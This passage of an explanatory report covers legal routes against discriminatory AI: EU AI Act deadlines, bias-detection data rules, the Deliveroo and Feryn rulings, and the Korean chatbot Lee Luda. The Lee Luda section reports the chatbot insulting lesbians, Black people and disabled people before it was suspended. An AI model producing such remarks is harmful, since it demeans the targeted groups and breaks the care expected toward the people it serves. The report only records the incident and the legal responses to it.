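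Some other parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned most software that infers workers' or students' emotions. Since August 2026 developers have had to make sure that chatbot users are told they are talking to an AI. A right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems has also formally applied since August 2026, but it may be hard to use until the rules that classify systems as high-risk take effect in December 2027.

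Under certain conditions, the Omnibus also lets companies use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, without consent to detect and correct bias. The European Disability Forum warns that this could normalize large-scale use of such data. That would weaken privacy, but a company that cannot record people's ethnicity has to guess it, and wrong guesses can hide a disparity.

### Lee Luda

In December 2020 the South Korean company Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot that posed as a 20-year-old student. The company had trained it on private conversations that people had submitted to another of its apps. Users published insulting remarks the chatbot had made about lesbians, Black people and disabled people, and Scatter Lab suspended it within weeks.

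On February 3, 2021, civic groups asked the National Human Rights Commission of Korea to investigate the remarks and privacy violations and demanded changes in the law, as Daum's *Civic groups file petition over human rights violations by chatbot Luda* reports. The commission dismissed the complaint later that year. It reasoned that it had no power to investigate Luda's hate speech because Luda "is not a person," according to Lee Gwan-ju's *Human Rights Commission "Cannot Investigate Hate Speech as It Is Not a Person"*. It also declined to investigate whether state agencies had failed to protect the public.

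The groups called this a misunderstanding of AI and of responsibility. Their objection was reasonable, since investigating the company that built and released a chatbot doesn't require treating the chatbot as a person. But the complaint might have failed anyway, because the commission investigates human rights violations by state institutions and discrimination that causes a disadvantage. It dismissed a complaint about an author's allegedly sexist remarks on those grounds, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Human Rights Commission Dismisses Petition Over Yoo Simin's Remarks About Seol Nanyeong*. Luda's users had received an offensive answer, but the chatbot had not denied them a job or a service.

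An American user would face a similar obstacle, since a slur from a public chatbot usually falls outside the settings that civil rights law covers. American developers might also raise free speech or immunity for online platforms, neither of which the Korean commission relied on. Korea's privacy regulator did act, fining Scatter Lab about 103 million won (less than $100,000) in April 2021 for misusing the conversations. The human rights commission treated the remarks as a matter for policy and in 2022 recommended AI guidelines to the government.

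### What makes enforcement easier or harder

Organizations can challenge discrimination more easily when they do not have to find a victim first. In *Feryn* (2008), the Court of Justice held that a Belgian company discriminated by announcing that it would not hire immigrants, even though nobody had identified a rejected applicant. Global Witness likewise did not have to find a woman who had missed out on a mechanic's job. Without such a victim, it would have had serious difficulty establishing standing in a US federal court.

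Organizations can also win binding rulings in court. Italian unions sued Deliveroo over software that lowered couriers' priority for shifts when they canceled late, whatever the reason. In December 2020 a court in Bologna found indirect discrimination because the software treated couriers who were on strike or ill the same as those who simply failed to appear. The court awarded the unions €50,000.

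Individual cases are much harder to sustain. Manjang needed two organizations to pay for two and a half years of litigation that never reached a full hearing. Under EU law, claimants at least do not have to pursue the developer, because the employer remains responsible to them even if the developer caused the bias (*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, 2023).

Large platforms make it harder to decide whom to compare. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) notes that a job ad on a global platform could arguably reach the whole world, so a court might use global, national or local figures. Global Witness largely avoided this problem because the skew it found was so large. With a smaller skew, the outcome could depend on which comparison group the court chose.

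Equality bodies work well for a company like Breeze, which wanted to comply and got free advice, but they have less influence over one like Meta, which publicly rejected the French decision. Two EU directives adopted in 2024 gave member states until June 2026 to provide equality bodies with adequate resources and the powers to investigate and take part in court cases. Each state may still choose whether its equality body issues binding decisions or only opinions.
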